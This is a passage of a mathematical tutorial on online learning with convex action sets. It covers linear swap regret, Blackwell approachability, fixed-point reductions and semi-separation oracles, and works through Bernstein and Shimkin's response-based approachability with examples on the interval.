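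When best responses tie, the target set S can depend on whether it includes all of them or only the one picked by a fixed rule. Suppose there are two actions and the only possible loss vector is (1, 1). Every action is then a best response. A fixed rule picks one of them, so S is a single point, whereas including all best responses would make S a segment. The fixed rule can therefore make the target smaller but never larger, and a learner who reaches the smaller target has also reached the larger one.

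### From distance to regret

The approachability loss is the distance from κ̄ to S, here in the Frobenius norm. Anagnostides and colleagues bound the regret by this distance. Let s be the point of S closest to κ̄. For every self-map (M, a),

⟨(I, 0) − (M, a), κ̄⟩ = ⟨(I, 0) − (M, a), s⟩ + ⟨(I, 0) − (M, a), κ̄ − s⟩.

The first term on the right is at most zero because s lies in S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is at most ‖(I, 0) − (M, a)‖ · ‖κ̄ − s‖. The identity is itself a self-map, so by the triangle inequality ‖(I, 0) − (M, a)‖ is at most twice the largest norm of a self-map. Hence

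linear swap regret ≤ 2T · (distance from κ̄ to S) · (largest Frobenius norm of a self-map).

The tutorial chapter *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability* gives the same proof for gains instead of losses, with maxima in place of minima.

Two quantities remain to be bounded. One is the size of the self-maps,

R = max over (M, a) in End(P) of ‖(M, a)‖.

The other is the size of the payoffs, which determines how fast the learner can approach S. The squared norm of (ℓ⊗p, ℓ) is ‖ℓ‖²‖p‖² + ‖ℓ‖², so the largest payoff has norm

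G = max over ℓ in L and p in P of ‖ℓ‖ · √(‖p‖² + 1).

All payoffs and all points of S lie in K, so no two of them are more than 2G apart. Blackwell's algorithm therefore brings κ̄ within 2G/√T of S, and

linear swap regret ≤ 4GR√T.

The dimension d does not appear explicitly, but both G and R can grow with it.

### The interval, worked out in full

Let P and L both be the interval [−1, 1]. The learner picks p from P, the adversary picks ℓ from L, and the loss is ℓp. The payoff is the point (ℓp, ℓ) in the plane, so the average payoff κ̄ = (κ₁, κ₂) has the average loss as κ₁ and the average of ℓ as κ₂.

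The payoff of a single round satisfies |κ₁| ≤ |κ₂|, because |ℓp| is at most |ℓ|. The possible payoffs therefore form two triangles that meet at the origin, one above it and one below. Their convex hull K is the square [−1, 1]². For example, the point (1, 0) is the average of the payoffs (1, 1) and (1, −1), although no single round has that payoff.

The best response is −1 if ℓ is positive and 1 if ℓ is negative, so the best-response payoffs are the points (−|ℓ|, ℓ). They form a V lying on its side, with its tip at the origin and its arms ending at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their convex hull S is the triangle with these three points as corners, which is the part of the square where κ₁ ≤ −|κ₂|.

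An affine map φ(p) = mp + a sends [−1, 1] into itself exactly when |m| + |a| ≤ 1. The pairs (m, a) fill a diamond whose corners are the identity (1, 0), the reflection (−1, 0) and the two constant maps (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average loss after the swap is mκ₁ + aκ₂. Its smallest value over the diamond occurs at a corner and equals −max(|κ₁|, |κ₂|), so

average linear swap regret = κ₁ + max(|κ₁|, |κ₂|).

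This is zero exactly when κ₁ ≤ 0 and |κ₂| ≤ −κ₁, which is the condition for κ̄ to lie in the triangle. So on the interval, S is the region of no linear swap regret.

Every pair in the diamond has length at most 1, so R = 1 and the average regret is at most twice the distance to S.

| κ̄ | Play that produces it | Average regret | Distance to S | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | p = 0 and ℓ = 1 in every round | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
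| (1, 0) | ℓ alternates between 1 and −1, and p = ℓ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | p = 1 and ℓ = 1 in every round | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (−1, 0) | ℓ alternates between 1 and −1, and p = −ℓ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case κ̄ = (0, 1) is the earlier example of a learner who always plays 0, and the best swap is the constant map to −1. The closest point of S is (−½, ½), on the upper slanted side, at a distance of 1/√2. For κ̄ = (1, 0), the closest point is the origin and the best swap is the reflection. The bound equals the regret in this second case, so no smaller constant can replace the factor 2 in the reduction in general.

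Blackwell's algorithm also has a simple form here. If κ̄ lies to the right of the triangle, with κ₁ ≥ |κ₂| and κ₁ > 0, the closest point of S is the origin. The learner needs ℓ(κ₁p + κ₂) ≤ 0 for every ℓ, so it plays p = −κ₂/κ₁. If κ̄ lies above or below this region and outside S, the closest point is on a slanted side, and the learner plays −1 if κ₂ is positive and 1 if κ₂ is negative. For example, at κ̄ = (0, 1) the learner plays −1, and the new payoff (−ℓ, ℓ) lies on the line through the upper side of S for every ℓ.

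### When the target is smaller than the no-regret region

On the simplex, too, if S includes all best responses, zero linear swap regret is enough to put κ̄ in the target. Column i of the average of ℓ⊗p is the average probability of action i times ℓ⁽ⁱ⁾, the average loss vector weighted by the probability of i in each round. If the swap regret is zero, the diagonal entry is the smallest in each column, so action i is a best response to ℓ⁽ⁱ⁾. Splitting κ̄ by column therefore gives a mixture of best-response payoffs. Fishelson and Mohri show that the distance to this target is exactly half the average swap regret when distance is measured by summing the largest absolute entry of each column. In the three-action table above, the distance is ⅓ and the average regret is ⅔.

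For other pairs of action and loss sets, κ̄ can have zero linear swap regret and still lie outside S. Let P be the unit disc and let L be the smaller diamond |ℓ₁| + |ℓ₂| ≤ 1. The play repeats four rounds:

| ℓ | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 |
| (0, −1) | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 |

The losses average to zero, and the average of ℓ⊗p has the rows (−0.4, −0.3) and (−0.3, −0.4). With the unit vectors u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2, this matrix equals −0.7 u⊗u − 0.1 v⊗v. After a swap (M, a), the average loss is

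−0.7⟨u, Mu⟩ − 0.1⟨v, Mv⟩.

The constant a drops out because the losses average to zero. If φ maps the disc into itself, φ(p) and φ(−p) are at most 2 apart, and their difference is 2Mp, so M never lengthens a vector. Both inner products are then at most 1, and the average loss after the swap is at least −0.8. The learner's average loss was already −0.8 without the swap, so the linear swap regret is zero.

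To show that κ̄ lies outside S, take the linear function

F(κ) = −κ₁₁ − κ₂₂ − 0.8κ₁₂,

where κᵢⱼ is the entry of the matrix part in row i and column j. The best response to a nonzero ℓ is −ℓ/‖ℓ‖, so the corresponding payoff has F = ‖ℓ‖ + 0.8ℓ₁ℓ₂/‖ℓ‖. Lengthening ℓ increases F in proportion, so it is enough to check the edge of the diamond, where |ℓ₁| + |ℓ₂| = 1. If r is the length of ℓ, the product ℓ₁ℓ₂ is at most (1 − r²)/2 there, and therefore F ≤ 0.6r + 0.4/r. This expression is convex in r and at most 1 at both ends of the range from 1/√2 to 1. So F is at most 1 on all of S, but F(κ̄) = 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. However often the four rounds repeat, κ̄ stays more than 0.02 away from S.

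This happens because the loss set is restricted. If L were the whole disc, κ̄ would belong to S, as a mixture of best-response payoffs to ±u (total weight 0.7), ±v (total weight 0.1) and the zero loss (weight 0.2). But u and v lie outside the diamond, so the adversary could never have chosen them. Linear swap regret compares the play with self-maps of P, regardless of which other losses were possible, but κ̄ lies in S only if it is a mixture of best-response payoffs to losses in L.

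Reaching S is therefore a stronger requirement than having no linear swap regret. It corresponds to having no profile swap regret, a larger quantity that is zero on S. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that profile swap regret can grow in proportion to T while linear swap regret stays at zero. Their proof uses a Bayesian game that Mansour, Mohri and colleagues constructed in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022). That paper compares linear swap regret with polytope swap regret, which splits each of the learner's actions into corners of P to minimise the regret and then allows any swap of corners. Linear and polytope swap regret can differ substantially even when the learner has only two actions and two possible pieces of private information.

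## Why are the standard algorithms hard to run on a general convex set?

The two standard ways to keep linear swap regret low are to approach S with Blackwell's algorithm or to use a reduction to external regret that Gordon and colleagues published in 2008. Both give regret that grows like √T. But Blackwell's algorithm has to project onto S and the reduction has to optimise over End(P), and neither computation is tractable for a general convex set.

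### Playing fixed points

The reduction takes any algorithm with low external regret on convex sets and uses it to choose affine self-maps of P instead of actions. This works because the set of these maps, End(P), is convex. A mixture of two affine self-maps is also an affine self-map.

1. The external-regret algorithm picks a self-map φₜ from End(P).
2. The learner plays a fixed point of φₜ, which is a point pₜ of P with φₜ(pₜ) = pₜ.
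3. The learner observes ℓₜ and passes κₜ = (ℓₜ⊗pₜ, ℓₜ) to the external-regret algorithm as its loss vector.

With this loss vector, any self-map φ has the loss ⟨φ, κₜ⟩ = ⟨ℓₜ, φ(pₜ)⟩. Since pₜ = φₜ(pₜ), the learner's own loss ⟨ℓₜ, pₜ⟩ equals ⟨φₜ, κₜ⟩. Therefore

Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, pₜ⟩ − min over φ of Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, φ(pₜ)⟩ = Σₜ ⟨φₜ, κₜ⟩ − min over φ of Σₜ ⟨φ, κₜ⟩.

The left side is the learner's linear swap regret and the right side is the external regret of the algorithm that picks the maps, so the two regrets are equal.

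On the interval [−1, 1], for example, suppose the algorithm picks φ(p) = ½p − ¼. The learner plays the fixed point, −½. If ℓ = 1, the learner's loss is −½ and κ = (−½, 1). The map's loss is ½ · (−½) − ¼ · 1, which is also −½.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous self-map of P. When φ is affine, there is a simpler proof. For any p in P, applying φ to the average of the n points p, φ(p), ..., φⁿ⁻¹(p) changes that average by (φⁿ(p) − p)/n. This change tends to zero because P is bounded, so by compactness some limit of the averages is a fixed point. To find a fixed point, the learner solves the linear equations p = Mp + a within P. On the simplex the fixed point is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, and Farina and Perdomo list Blum and Mansour's algorithm as a special case of the reduction. They also note that any efficient algorithm for Φ-regret yields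 an efficient way to compute fixed points (on average, for nonlinear maps), so no efficient method can avoid this step.

Gordon and colleagues used the reduction to learn correlated equilibria in games with polyhedral action sets exponentially more efficiently than earlier algorithms could. They also gave the first algorithm of its type for extensive-form correlated equilibria, a related notion for sequential games.

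### The rate in principle

The regret depends on which external-regret algorithm picks the maps. Continuous exponential weights is a good choice in theory. It gives every point φ of a convex set the weight exp(−η × total loss of φ so far), where η is a step size, and plays the weighted average of the points. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that on an n-dimensional set its external regret is of order √(nT), up to logarithmic factors, if the losses lie between −1 and 1.

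The proof compares two estimates of W, the average weight over the whole set after T rounds. Each round multiplies the average weight by at most exp(−η × the algorithm's loss + η²/2), by a standard inequality for bounded random variables. Hence

log W ≤ −η × (algorithm's total loss) + η²T/2.

For the other estimate, shrink the whole set towards its best point by a factor ε. The small copy has a fraction εⁿ of the volume, and the total loss of each of its points exceeds the best total loss by at most 2εT. Hence

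log W ≥ n log ε − η × (best total loss + 2εT).

With ε = 1/T, the two estimates together give

external regret ≤ (n log T)/η + ηT/2 + 2,

which is √(2nT log T) + 2 for the best η.

A self-map has d² entries in M and d in a, so n = d(d+1). Its losses ⟨ℓₜ, φ(pₜ)⟩ lie between −1 and 1, because φ(pₜ) is a point of P. The linear swap regret is therefore Õ(d√T), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the lengths of the vectors in P and L, unlike the bound 4GR√T from approachability.

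To compute the weighted average, however, the algorithm must determine which affine maps belong to End(P). Gradient descent has the same problem, because it must project onto End(P) after each step.

### Polytopes with a short description

We cannot test whether a map belongs to End(P) by checking every point of P, because there are infinitely many. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which a short test is enough.

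- If P is the convex hull of m listed corners, one checks that φ sends each corner into P. Because φ is affine, the other points need no check.
- If P consists of the points x that satisfy m listed inequalities ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ ≤ hᵢ, one finds the largest value of ⟨gᵢ, φ(p)⟩ over P for each i and checks that it is at most hᵢ. This takes m linear programs.

The reduction runs in polynomial time if either the list of corners or the list of inequalities is short. The d-dimensional cube, for example, has 2^d corners but is defined by only 2d inequalities. The strategy sets of Bayesian and sequential games also have few inequalities, so the reduction is efficient on them too.

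Listed inequalities even lead to an explicit description of End(P). Write the inequalities together as Gx ≤ h, with the vectors gᵢ as the rows of a matrix G. By linear programming duality, (M, a) is a self-map exactly when some m×m matrix Y with nonnegative entries satisfies

YG = GM and Yh ≤ h − Ga.

These conditions are linear in M, a and Y together, so standard solvers can optimise over End(P) or project onto it.

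### Sets known only through an oracle

Other sets have no short list. The spanning-tree polytope, whose corners correspond to the ways of connecting all points of a network without loops, has too many corners and too many inequalities. A curved body has no finite list at all. An algorithm can still work with such a set through an oracle, a subroutine that answers one kind of question about P:

- A membership oracle decides whether a given point is in P.
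- A separation oracle also returns a hyperplane between P and the point if the point is outside.
- An optimisation oracle finds a point of P that maximises a given linear function.

If P contains a ball of known radius and lies inside a larger known ball, any of these oracles can be used to implement the others in polynomial time.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that an oracle for P does not give an efficient membership test for End(P). In their proof, P is either the unit ball or the unit ball with a thin cap removed. The capped ball contains the points x of the unit ball with ⟨x, u⟩ ≤ 1 − 1/(2d), for some unit vector u. The map to test is

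φ(x) = −(1 − 1/(4d)) x.

The map φ sends the full ball into itself. It does not do the same for the capped ball, which contains −u, because φ(−u) = (1 − 1/(4d))u lies in the missing cap. An algorithm that correctly decides whether φ is a self-map must therefore determine whether a cap is missing.

There are 2^d unit vectors u whose coordinates are all ±1/√d, and their caps do not overlap. If the i-th coordinate of a point in the unit ball is zero or has the opposite sign to uᵢ, the point's inner product with u is at most √(1 − 1/d). This is less than 1 − 1/(2d), so the point is outside the cap of u. Any two of these vectors differ in the sign of some coordinate, so every point is outside the cap of at least one of them. A membership query can therefore rule out at most one cap. If P is the full ball, the algorithm needs 2^d queries to be certain, which is more than 10¹⁵ for d = 50. Rounding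 does not cause this difficulty, because changing the matrix of φ by less than 1/(4d) never changes the answer.

The result also makes it intractable to compute the linear swap regret of a given history exactly, because the computation is a linear optimisation over End(P), and a suitable history of losses and actions can produce any linear objective. A learner can still keep this regret low in polynomial time.

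### Semi-separation

The proof that the two regrets are equal requires only that φₜ have a fixed point in P, not that it be a self-map. The fixed-point condition is easy to test with an oracle for P, by minimising the convex function ‖φₜ(p) − p‖² over P and checking whether the minimum is zero.

One cannot replace End(P) with the larger set of all affine maps that have a fixed point in P, because that set is not convex. On the interval [−1, 1], the constant map to 1 has the fixed point 1, and the map p → 2p + 1 has the fixed point −1. Their even mixture is p → p + 1, which has no fixed point. If ℓ = −1 in every round, the mixture lowers the loss by exactly 1 per round whatever the learner plays, so at least one of the two original maps lowers the total loss over T rounds by T or more, and no learner can have low regret against both.

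Daskalakis and colleagues therefore use a semi-separation oracle, which takes an affine map φ and returns either a fixed point of φ in P or a half-space that contains End(P) but not φ.

1. Find the point p* of P that minimises ‖φ(p) − p‖. If the minimum is zero, return p*.
2. Otherwise let u = φ(p*) − p*. This is the shortest vector in the convex set of all displacements φ(p) − p, so ⟨φ(p) − p, u⟩ > 0 for every p in P. In other words, φ moves every point of P forward in the direction u.
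3. Find the point q of P that lies furthest in the direction u. The map φ moves q even further and so out of P. Return the condition ⟨ψ(q), u⟩ ≤ ⟨q, u⟩, which every self-map ψ satisfies and φ violates.

The condition is linear in the entries of ψ, so it defines a half-space. For p → p + 1 on the interval, u = 1 and q = 1, so the condition on a map p → mp + a is m + a ≤ 1. This inequality defines one side of the diamond |m| + |a| ≤ 1, which is End(P).

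The oracle does not detect every map that leaves P. The map in the hardness proof multiplies by a negative number, so its fixed point is 0 on both the full ball and the capped ball. The oracle returns 0 in both cases, and the learner plays it without determining whether a cap is missing.

### The learning algorithm and its cost

The algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues is a form of gradient descent. After each round it moves from φₜ to φₜ − βκₜ, where β is the step size. It then projects onto a shell, a set larger than End(P) and bounded by known half-spaces, whereas ordinary gradient descent would project onto End(P) itself. If the projected map has no fixed point in P, the oracle supplies a new half-space, which makes the shell smaller.

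Removing one map at a time could take too long, so the algorithm removes whole regions with the ellipsoid method. This method encloses a region in an ellipsoid and tests the centre. If the oracle returns a half-space, the method encloses what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats the test. In n dimensions, each cut multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most exp(−1/(2(n+1))). The algorithm searches a small ball around φₜ − βκₜ this way. If almost none of the ball remains in the shell, it enlarges the ball slightly and searches again, until it finds a map with a fixed point. That map is close to the projection onto the final shell.

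The shell changes from round to round but always contains End(P), so projecting onto it never increases the distance to any self-map. The usual analysis of gradient descent therefore still applies. If End(P) lies in a ball of radius r, the regret is at most of order

r²/β + β Σₜ ‖κₜ‖².

To bound r, Daskalakis and colleagues put P in isotropic position, where a uniformly random point of P has mean 0 and identity covariance. P then contains the ball of radius 1 and lies inside the ball of radius d + 1. If each coordinate of ℓ is between −1 and 1, r is at most 4d² and ‖κₜ‖ is at most 2d^(3/2). They choose β = 4/√T, which makes the first term of order d⁴√T and the second of order d³√T, so the regret bound is of order d⁴√T.

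Part of this large power of d comes from the scaling and the step size. If |⟨ℓ, p⟩| ≤ 1 instead, then ‖ℓ‖ ≤ 1 because P contains the unit ball, so ‖κₜ‖ is only of order d. The best β in the same formula then gives d³√T, which is still about d² times the rate of continuous exponential weights. Anagnostides and colleagues calculate that, under the published bound, bringing the average regret down to ε takes on the order of d⁸/ε² rounds.

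The running time per round is polynomial in d and T, but the polynomial is large. At the precision the proof requires, the algorithm may enlarge its search ball up to 2,048 d⁸T² times in a single round, running the ellipsoid method again each time. For d = 10 and T = 1,000, this limit is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Farina and Perdomo avoid semi-separation and improve the rate by forecasting the losses and playing best responses to the forecasts.

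### Projecting onto S

The hard step in Blackwell's algorithm is the projection onto S. The minimax step can be done with ordinary oracles for P and L, and the algorithm does not use End(P).

S is convex, but we define it only by the payoffs that generate it. To maximise a linear function ⟨U, κ⟩ over S, we must find the loss ℓ that maximises ⟨U, (ℓ⊗b(ℓ), ℓ)⟩. On a polytope, the best response b(ℓ) jumps between corners as ℓ changes, so this objective can have many separate local maxima. In a game, this is the problem of a leader who commits to a strategy knowing that the follower will play a best response, and the most the leader can get is the Stackelberg value of the game.

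Mansour, Mohri and colleagues showed that even approximating the Stackelberg value of a Bayesian game to within some constant factor is NP-hard. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues deduced from this that approximating the distance from κ̄ to the target is also NP-hard. One could use a fast method for computing distances to build a separation oracle for the target, use that to build an optimisation oracle, and then use the optimisation oracle to compute the Stackelberg value.

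This difficulty remains even when P has a short description. In a Bayesian game, End(P) is tractable but the target is not. On the simplex both are tractable, and a target that includes all best responses needs only about d² inequalities to describe, one for each replacement of an action i by another action j.

Approachability gives a good bound if computing time does not matter. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider two players whose action sets lie in unit balls. The payoff is the tensor product of the two actions, and the target is the set of average payoffs with no profile swap regret, the quantity that determines whether an opponent can manipulate the learner. Every payoff vector has length at most 1, so by Blackwell's theorem the learner can bring the average payoff within 2/√T of the target after T rounds. This bound is information-theoretic, meaning that the argument shows a suitable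 strategy exists but not that a computer can run it quickly.

They then achieved the same rate, up to a constant factor, with a polynomial-time algorithm. As in the equivalence between approachability and no-regret learning, an online algorithm chooses the half-spaces, so the learner does not have to project. Ideally it would choose among the valid functions f(κ) = ⟨h, κ⟩ − c, those with ‖h‖ ≤ 1 and |c| ≤ 1 that are at most zero on the whole target. The largest value of a valid function at κ̄ is exactly the distance from κ̄ to the target. The set of valid functions is as intractable as the target itself, but it has an efficient semi-separation oracle. In the notation of actions p and losses ℓ, the oracle takes a function f and computes

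V = min over p of max over ℓ of f(ℓ⊗p).

- If V ≤ 0, the minimising action keeps f at or below zero for every ℓ. The learner can play this action, even if f is not valid.
- If V > 0, there is a loss ℓ* for which f is positive whatever the learner plays, including the best response b(ℓ*). Every valid function is at most zero at ℓ*⊗b(ℓ*), because this payoff is in the target. This inequality separates f from the valid functions.

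Each cut requires only the best response to a single loss. Given separation oracles for both players' action sets, the distance to the target shrinks like 1/√T, and each round takes time polynomial in T and the dimensions of the two sets. Like the algorithm for linear swap regret, this one runs the ellipsoid method in every round.

Neither bound depends on the dimension, because both action sets lie in unit balls. But bounding linear swap regret requires multiplying the distance by the largest norm of any self-map, which can be arbitrarily large even when the set lies in a unit ball. For example, in a rectangle centred at 0 with sides 1 and δ, the map (x, y) → (y/δ, 0) stretches the short side to the length of the long one and has norm 1/δ.

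## How does response-based approachability avoid projection?

Blackwell's algorithm needs the point of S closest to κ̄, which is intractable to compute for a general convex action set. Finding *some* point of S is much easier. The learner picks any loss ℓ and calculates the payoff (ℓ⊗b(ℓ), ℓ) of a best response b(ℓ) to it. *Response-Based Approachability with Applications to Generalized No-Regret Problems* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2015) showed that one such point per round is enough to approach the target at Blackwell's rate.

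### Two running averages

Bernstein and Shimkin's learner tracks the average κ̄ of the actual payoffs and the average s̄ of a second sequence s₁, s₂, …, which it constructs itself. Every sₜ lies in S, and S is convex, so s̄ lies in S too. The distance from κ̄ to S is therefore at most the distance from κ̄ to s̄. To approach S, the learner only has to bring the two averages together, which requires no description of S.

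Each sₜ is the payoff of a good reply to a fictitious loss ℓ* that the learner chooses. The response condition guarantees that every loss has a reply whose payoff lies in the target set. For swap regret, the reply to ℓ* is the best response b(ℓ*).

In every round, the learner solves a small game to find the fictitious loss ℓ* and its own action p together. It cannot choose ℓ* arbitrarily. If it always chose ℓ* = 0, for example, s̄ would stay at 0, and an adversary who repeated one nonzero loss would keep κ̄ a fixed distance from s̄.

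According to Bernstein and Shimkin, earlier response-based algorithms either responded to calibrated forecasts of the opponent's actions, which are hard to compute, or converged only at the rate T^(−1/4).

### The algorithm for linear swap regret

Anagnostides and colleagues apply the method to the target S of best-response payoffs. The learner stores the running sum of differences, U = Σ(κ − s), which has d² + d entries and starts at 0. Each round has four steps.

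1. Solve the game min over p in P, max over ℓ in L of ⟨U, (ℓ⊗p, ℓ)⟩. Let p be an optimal choice for the minimiser and ℓ* an optimal choice for the maximiser.
2. Play p and observe the actual loss ℓ.
3. Compute κ = (ℓ⊗p, ℓ) and s = (ℓ*⊗b(ℓ*), ℓ*).
4. Add κ − s to U.

If A is the matrix part of U and c its vector part, the payoff of the game is ⟨ℓ, Ap + c⟩. The learner chooses p in P to minimise the maximum of this payoff over ℓ in L. If L contains 0, this maximum is never negative, so any p in P with Ap + c = 0 is optimal. This equation resembles the fixed-point equation Mp + a = p in the reduction of Gordon and colleagues. But (A, c) need not come from a self-map, and the algorithm still works when no p in P solves Ap + c = 0.

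### Why the averages meet

The proof requires ⟨U, κ − s⟩ ≤ 0 in every round, where U is the sum before the round. The learner's p keeps the payoff at or below the value of the game, V, against every loss, including the actual one, so ⟨U, κ⟩ ≤ V.

By the minimax theorem, V is also what the maximiser can secure by moving first. Since ℓ* is optimal for the maximiser, no action brings the payoff against ℓ* below V. In particular b(ℓ*) does not, so V ≤ ⟨U, s⟩. Together,

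⟨U, κ⟩ ≤ V ≤ ⟨U, s⟩.

The second inequality would hold for any action in place of b(ℓ*). The best response matters only because it puts s in S.

Each difference κ − s is at most 2G long, where G is the length of the longest possible payoff, and it has a non-positive inner product with the sum of the earlier ones. By the Pythagorean lemma, U is at most 2G√T long after T rounds. Since U = T(κ̄ − s̄),

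distance from κ̄ to S ≤ ‖κ̄ − s̄‖ ≤ 2G/√T.

This is the same bound as for Blackwell's algorithm, so the linear swap regret is again at most 4GR√T, where R is the largest norm of a self-map.

The signs need care when working with gains instead of losses. Bernstein and Shimkin let the learner maximise and use the direction s̄ − κ̄. The tutorial chapter *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability* also lets the learner maximise but sums κ − s, so its inner products are non-negative, whereas the Pythagorean lemma requires them to be non-positive.

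Bernstein and Shimkin also explain the method as Blackwell's own algorithm in a different game. Suppose the learner chooses the pair (p, ℓ*), the opponent chooses a pair (q, ℓ), and the payoff is

(ℓ⊗p, ℓ) − (ℓ*⊗q, ℓ*).

A learner who knew the opponent's pair could copy it and get a payoff of 0. The response condition therefore holds for the target set {0}, and projecting onto a single point is trivial. Blackwell's algorithm brings the average payoff of this game to 0 for every choice of q, including q = b(ℓ*).

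### Four rounds on the interval

Let P and L both be the interval [−1, 1], and let κ = (ℓp, ℓ) and s = (−|ℓ*|, ℓ*). With U = (U₁, U₂), the payoff of the game is ℓ(U₁p + U₂), so the learner chooses p to minimise |U₁p + U₂|. Suppose the adversary's losses are 1, 1, 1 and −1.

| Round | U before | p | ℓ* | ℓ | κ | s | U after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
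| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (3, −1) |

Several of these choices break ties. In round 1 every p and every ℓ* is optimal. In round 2 every p is optimal because U₁ = 0, and the table uses p = 0. In rounds 3 and 4 the learner must play −1, but any ℓ* from 0 to 1 is optimal. In round 5 the learner solves 3p − 1 = 0 and plays ⅓.

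In each round of the table, κ − s is perpendicular to the previous U, so the squared lengths add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 8 = 10, the squared length of (3, −1).

The learner's total loss is 0, and always playing −1 would have given −2, so the regret after four rounds is 2. The average payoff κ̄ is (0, ½), which is 0.35 from S. The average s̄ is (−¾, ¾), which is 0.79 from κ̄. The theorem's upper bound on this last distance is √2, or about 1.41.

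Blackwell's algorithm does better on these losses. If it also starts with p = 0, it plays −1 in the next three rounds and has a regret of 1. The two runs first differ in round 2, when κ̄ = (0, 1). Blackwell's algorithm uses the direction to κ̄ from the closest point of S, (−½, ½), and this direction makes −1 the only good action. The response-based learner uses the direction from s̄, which is still at the origin. That direction is (0, 1), which gives the learner no reason to prefer any action. If the learner broke ties in favour of −1 from round 2 on, it would also have a regret of 1.

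### The separating hyperplane

For a given U, both methods use a hyperplane perpendicular to U and choose p so that the next payoff cannot land beyond it. Blackwell's hyperplane touches S where ⟨U, s⟩ is largest. The response-based hyperplane is the set of z with ⟨U, z⟩ = V. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that it is never further in the direction of U than Blackwell's, since V ≤ ⟨U, s⟩ for the stored point s. The learner can compute V from P and L alone, but finding the point where Blackwell's hyperplane touches S requires optimising over S.

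The two methods also use different directions U. Blackwell's direction starts from the point of S closest to κ̄, while the response-based direction starts from s̄, which can be anywhere in S, so the response-based learner sometimes moves κ̄ unnecessarily. On the interval, suppose the learner breaks the ties in round 1 with p = −1 and ℓ* = 0, and the loss is 1. Then κ̄ = (−1, 1), which is a corner of S, and the regret is zero. But U = (−1, 1), so in round 2 the learner plays p = 1 to bring κ̄ back towards the origin. If the loss is 1 again, the regret rises to 2, although repeating −1 would have kept it at zero.

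Bernstein and Shimkin (2013) prove in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, an earlier version of their article, that a simple change avoids this. Whenever κ̄ lies in the target, the learner sets s̄ to κ̄, which resets U to 0, and plays anything in the next round. The distance bound stays the same. The reset is needed because the two averages could otherwise diverge while the learner plays freely. But for linear swap regret, the learner would have to test whether κ̄ lies in S, which is intractable in general.

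### Problems with easy replies

Bernstein and Shimkin devised the algorithm for problems in which the learner knows how to reply to a known opponent but the target has a complicated shape. Both players choose from finite lists, and the target is the convex hull of the payoffs of the learner's replies. In Blackwell's formulation of external regret, for example, the payoff records the learner's reward and the opponent's action. The projection onto the target has no explicit formula, but the reply is just the best action against the known opponent.

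In problems with cost constraints, the learner maximises its average reward while keeping its average cost within a permitted set. One application is to combine several classifiers to detect as many true positives as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below a set limit. If the constraints are linear, the learner finds its reply to a known mix of opponent actions by solving a linear program. The highest reward from such a reply is generally not a convex function of the opponent's mix, and the learner cannot always reach it in the repeated game. The algorithm guarantees the lower convex hull of that function, which is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it.

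The target in this problem is unbounded, because more reward is always acceptable. If the average reward already exceeds the reward coordinate of s̄, reducing it to match would be wasteful. Bernstein and Shimkin therefore set the direction's reward coordinate to zero in that case, and keep the same convergence rate.

When the goal is reward per unit of cost, the learner maximises its average reward divided by its average cost. The reply is the single action with the best ratio against the opponent's mix. The proof uses the fact that κ̄ approaches s̄, an average of the payoffs of these best-ratio replies. The weaker fact that κ̄ approaches S does not give a useful guarantee by itself. In the long run, the learner's ratio is at least the value it could secure against any opponent, and it is strictly higher if the opponent's average play would have allowed a better ratio.

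Some costs depend on the whole average. In load balancing, for example, the learner spreads jobs over machines to keep the largest average load on any machine small. The reply gives each machine a probability inversely proportional to the load a job would put on it. If a job creates a load of 1 on one machine and 3 on another, the probabilities are ¾ and ¼, and each machine has an expected load of ¾. The original goal is already convex here, so in the long run the learner does as well as with the best fixed split in hindsight.

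### The cost of a round

To minimise linear swap regret, the learner solves one game over P and L and computes one best response in each round. It stores only U, so its memory use does not grow with the number of rounds. It does not have to test whether a map belongs to End(P) or call a semi-separation oracle.

If a short list of linear inequalities describes each of P and L, the game can be solved as a linear program. Suppose L consists of the ℓ with Hℓ ≤ h. By linear programming duality, the largest value of ⟨ℓ, Ap + c⟩ over L equals the smallest value of ⟨h, y⟩ over all nonnegative vectors y with Hᵀy = Ap + c, where Hᵀ is the transpose of H. The learner minimises ⟨h, y⟩ over p and y together, and the dual solution gives ℓ*.

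For other sets, an oracle that optimises linear functions over P is enough if L is the largest loss set that the scaling permits. A vector ℓ is then in L exactly when ⟨ℓ, p⟩ is between −1 and 1 for every p in P, which the learner can check with two oracle calls. The same oracle computes b(ℓ*).

A learner can also solve the game approximately by simulating it. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber and Massalha, 2025) analyses one such method. In our notation, online gradient descent picks a sequence of losses in L, and the oracle for P finds the best reply to each. After N steps, the average action and the average loss are a pair of strategies optimal up to an error of order 1/√N.

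Anagnostides and colleagues expect further savings in practice, because good solvers for zero-sum games already exist. They also note that consecutive games differ little, so an algorithm might be able to reuse earlier solutions.

### Errors in the inner game

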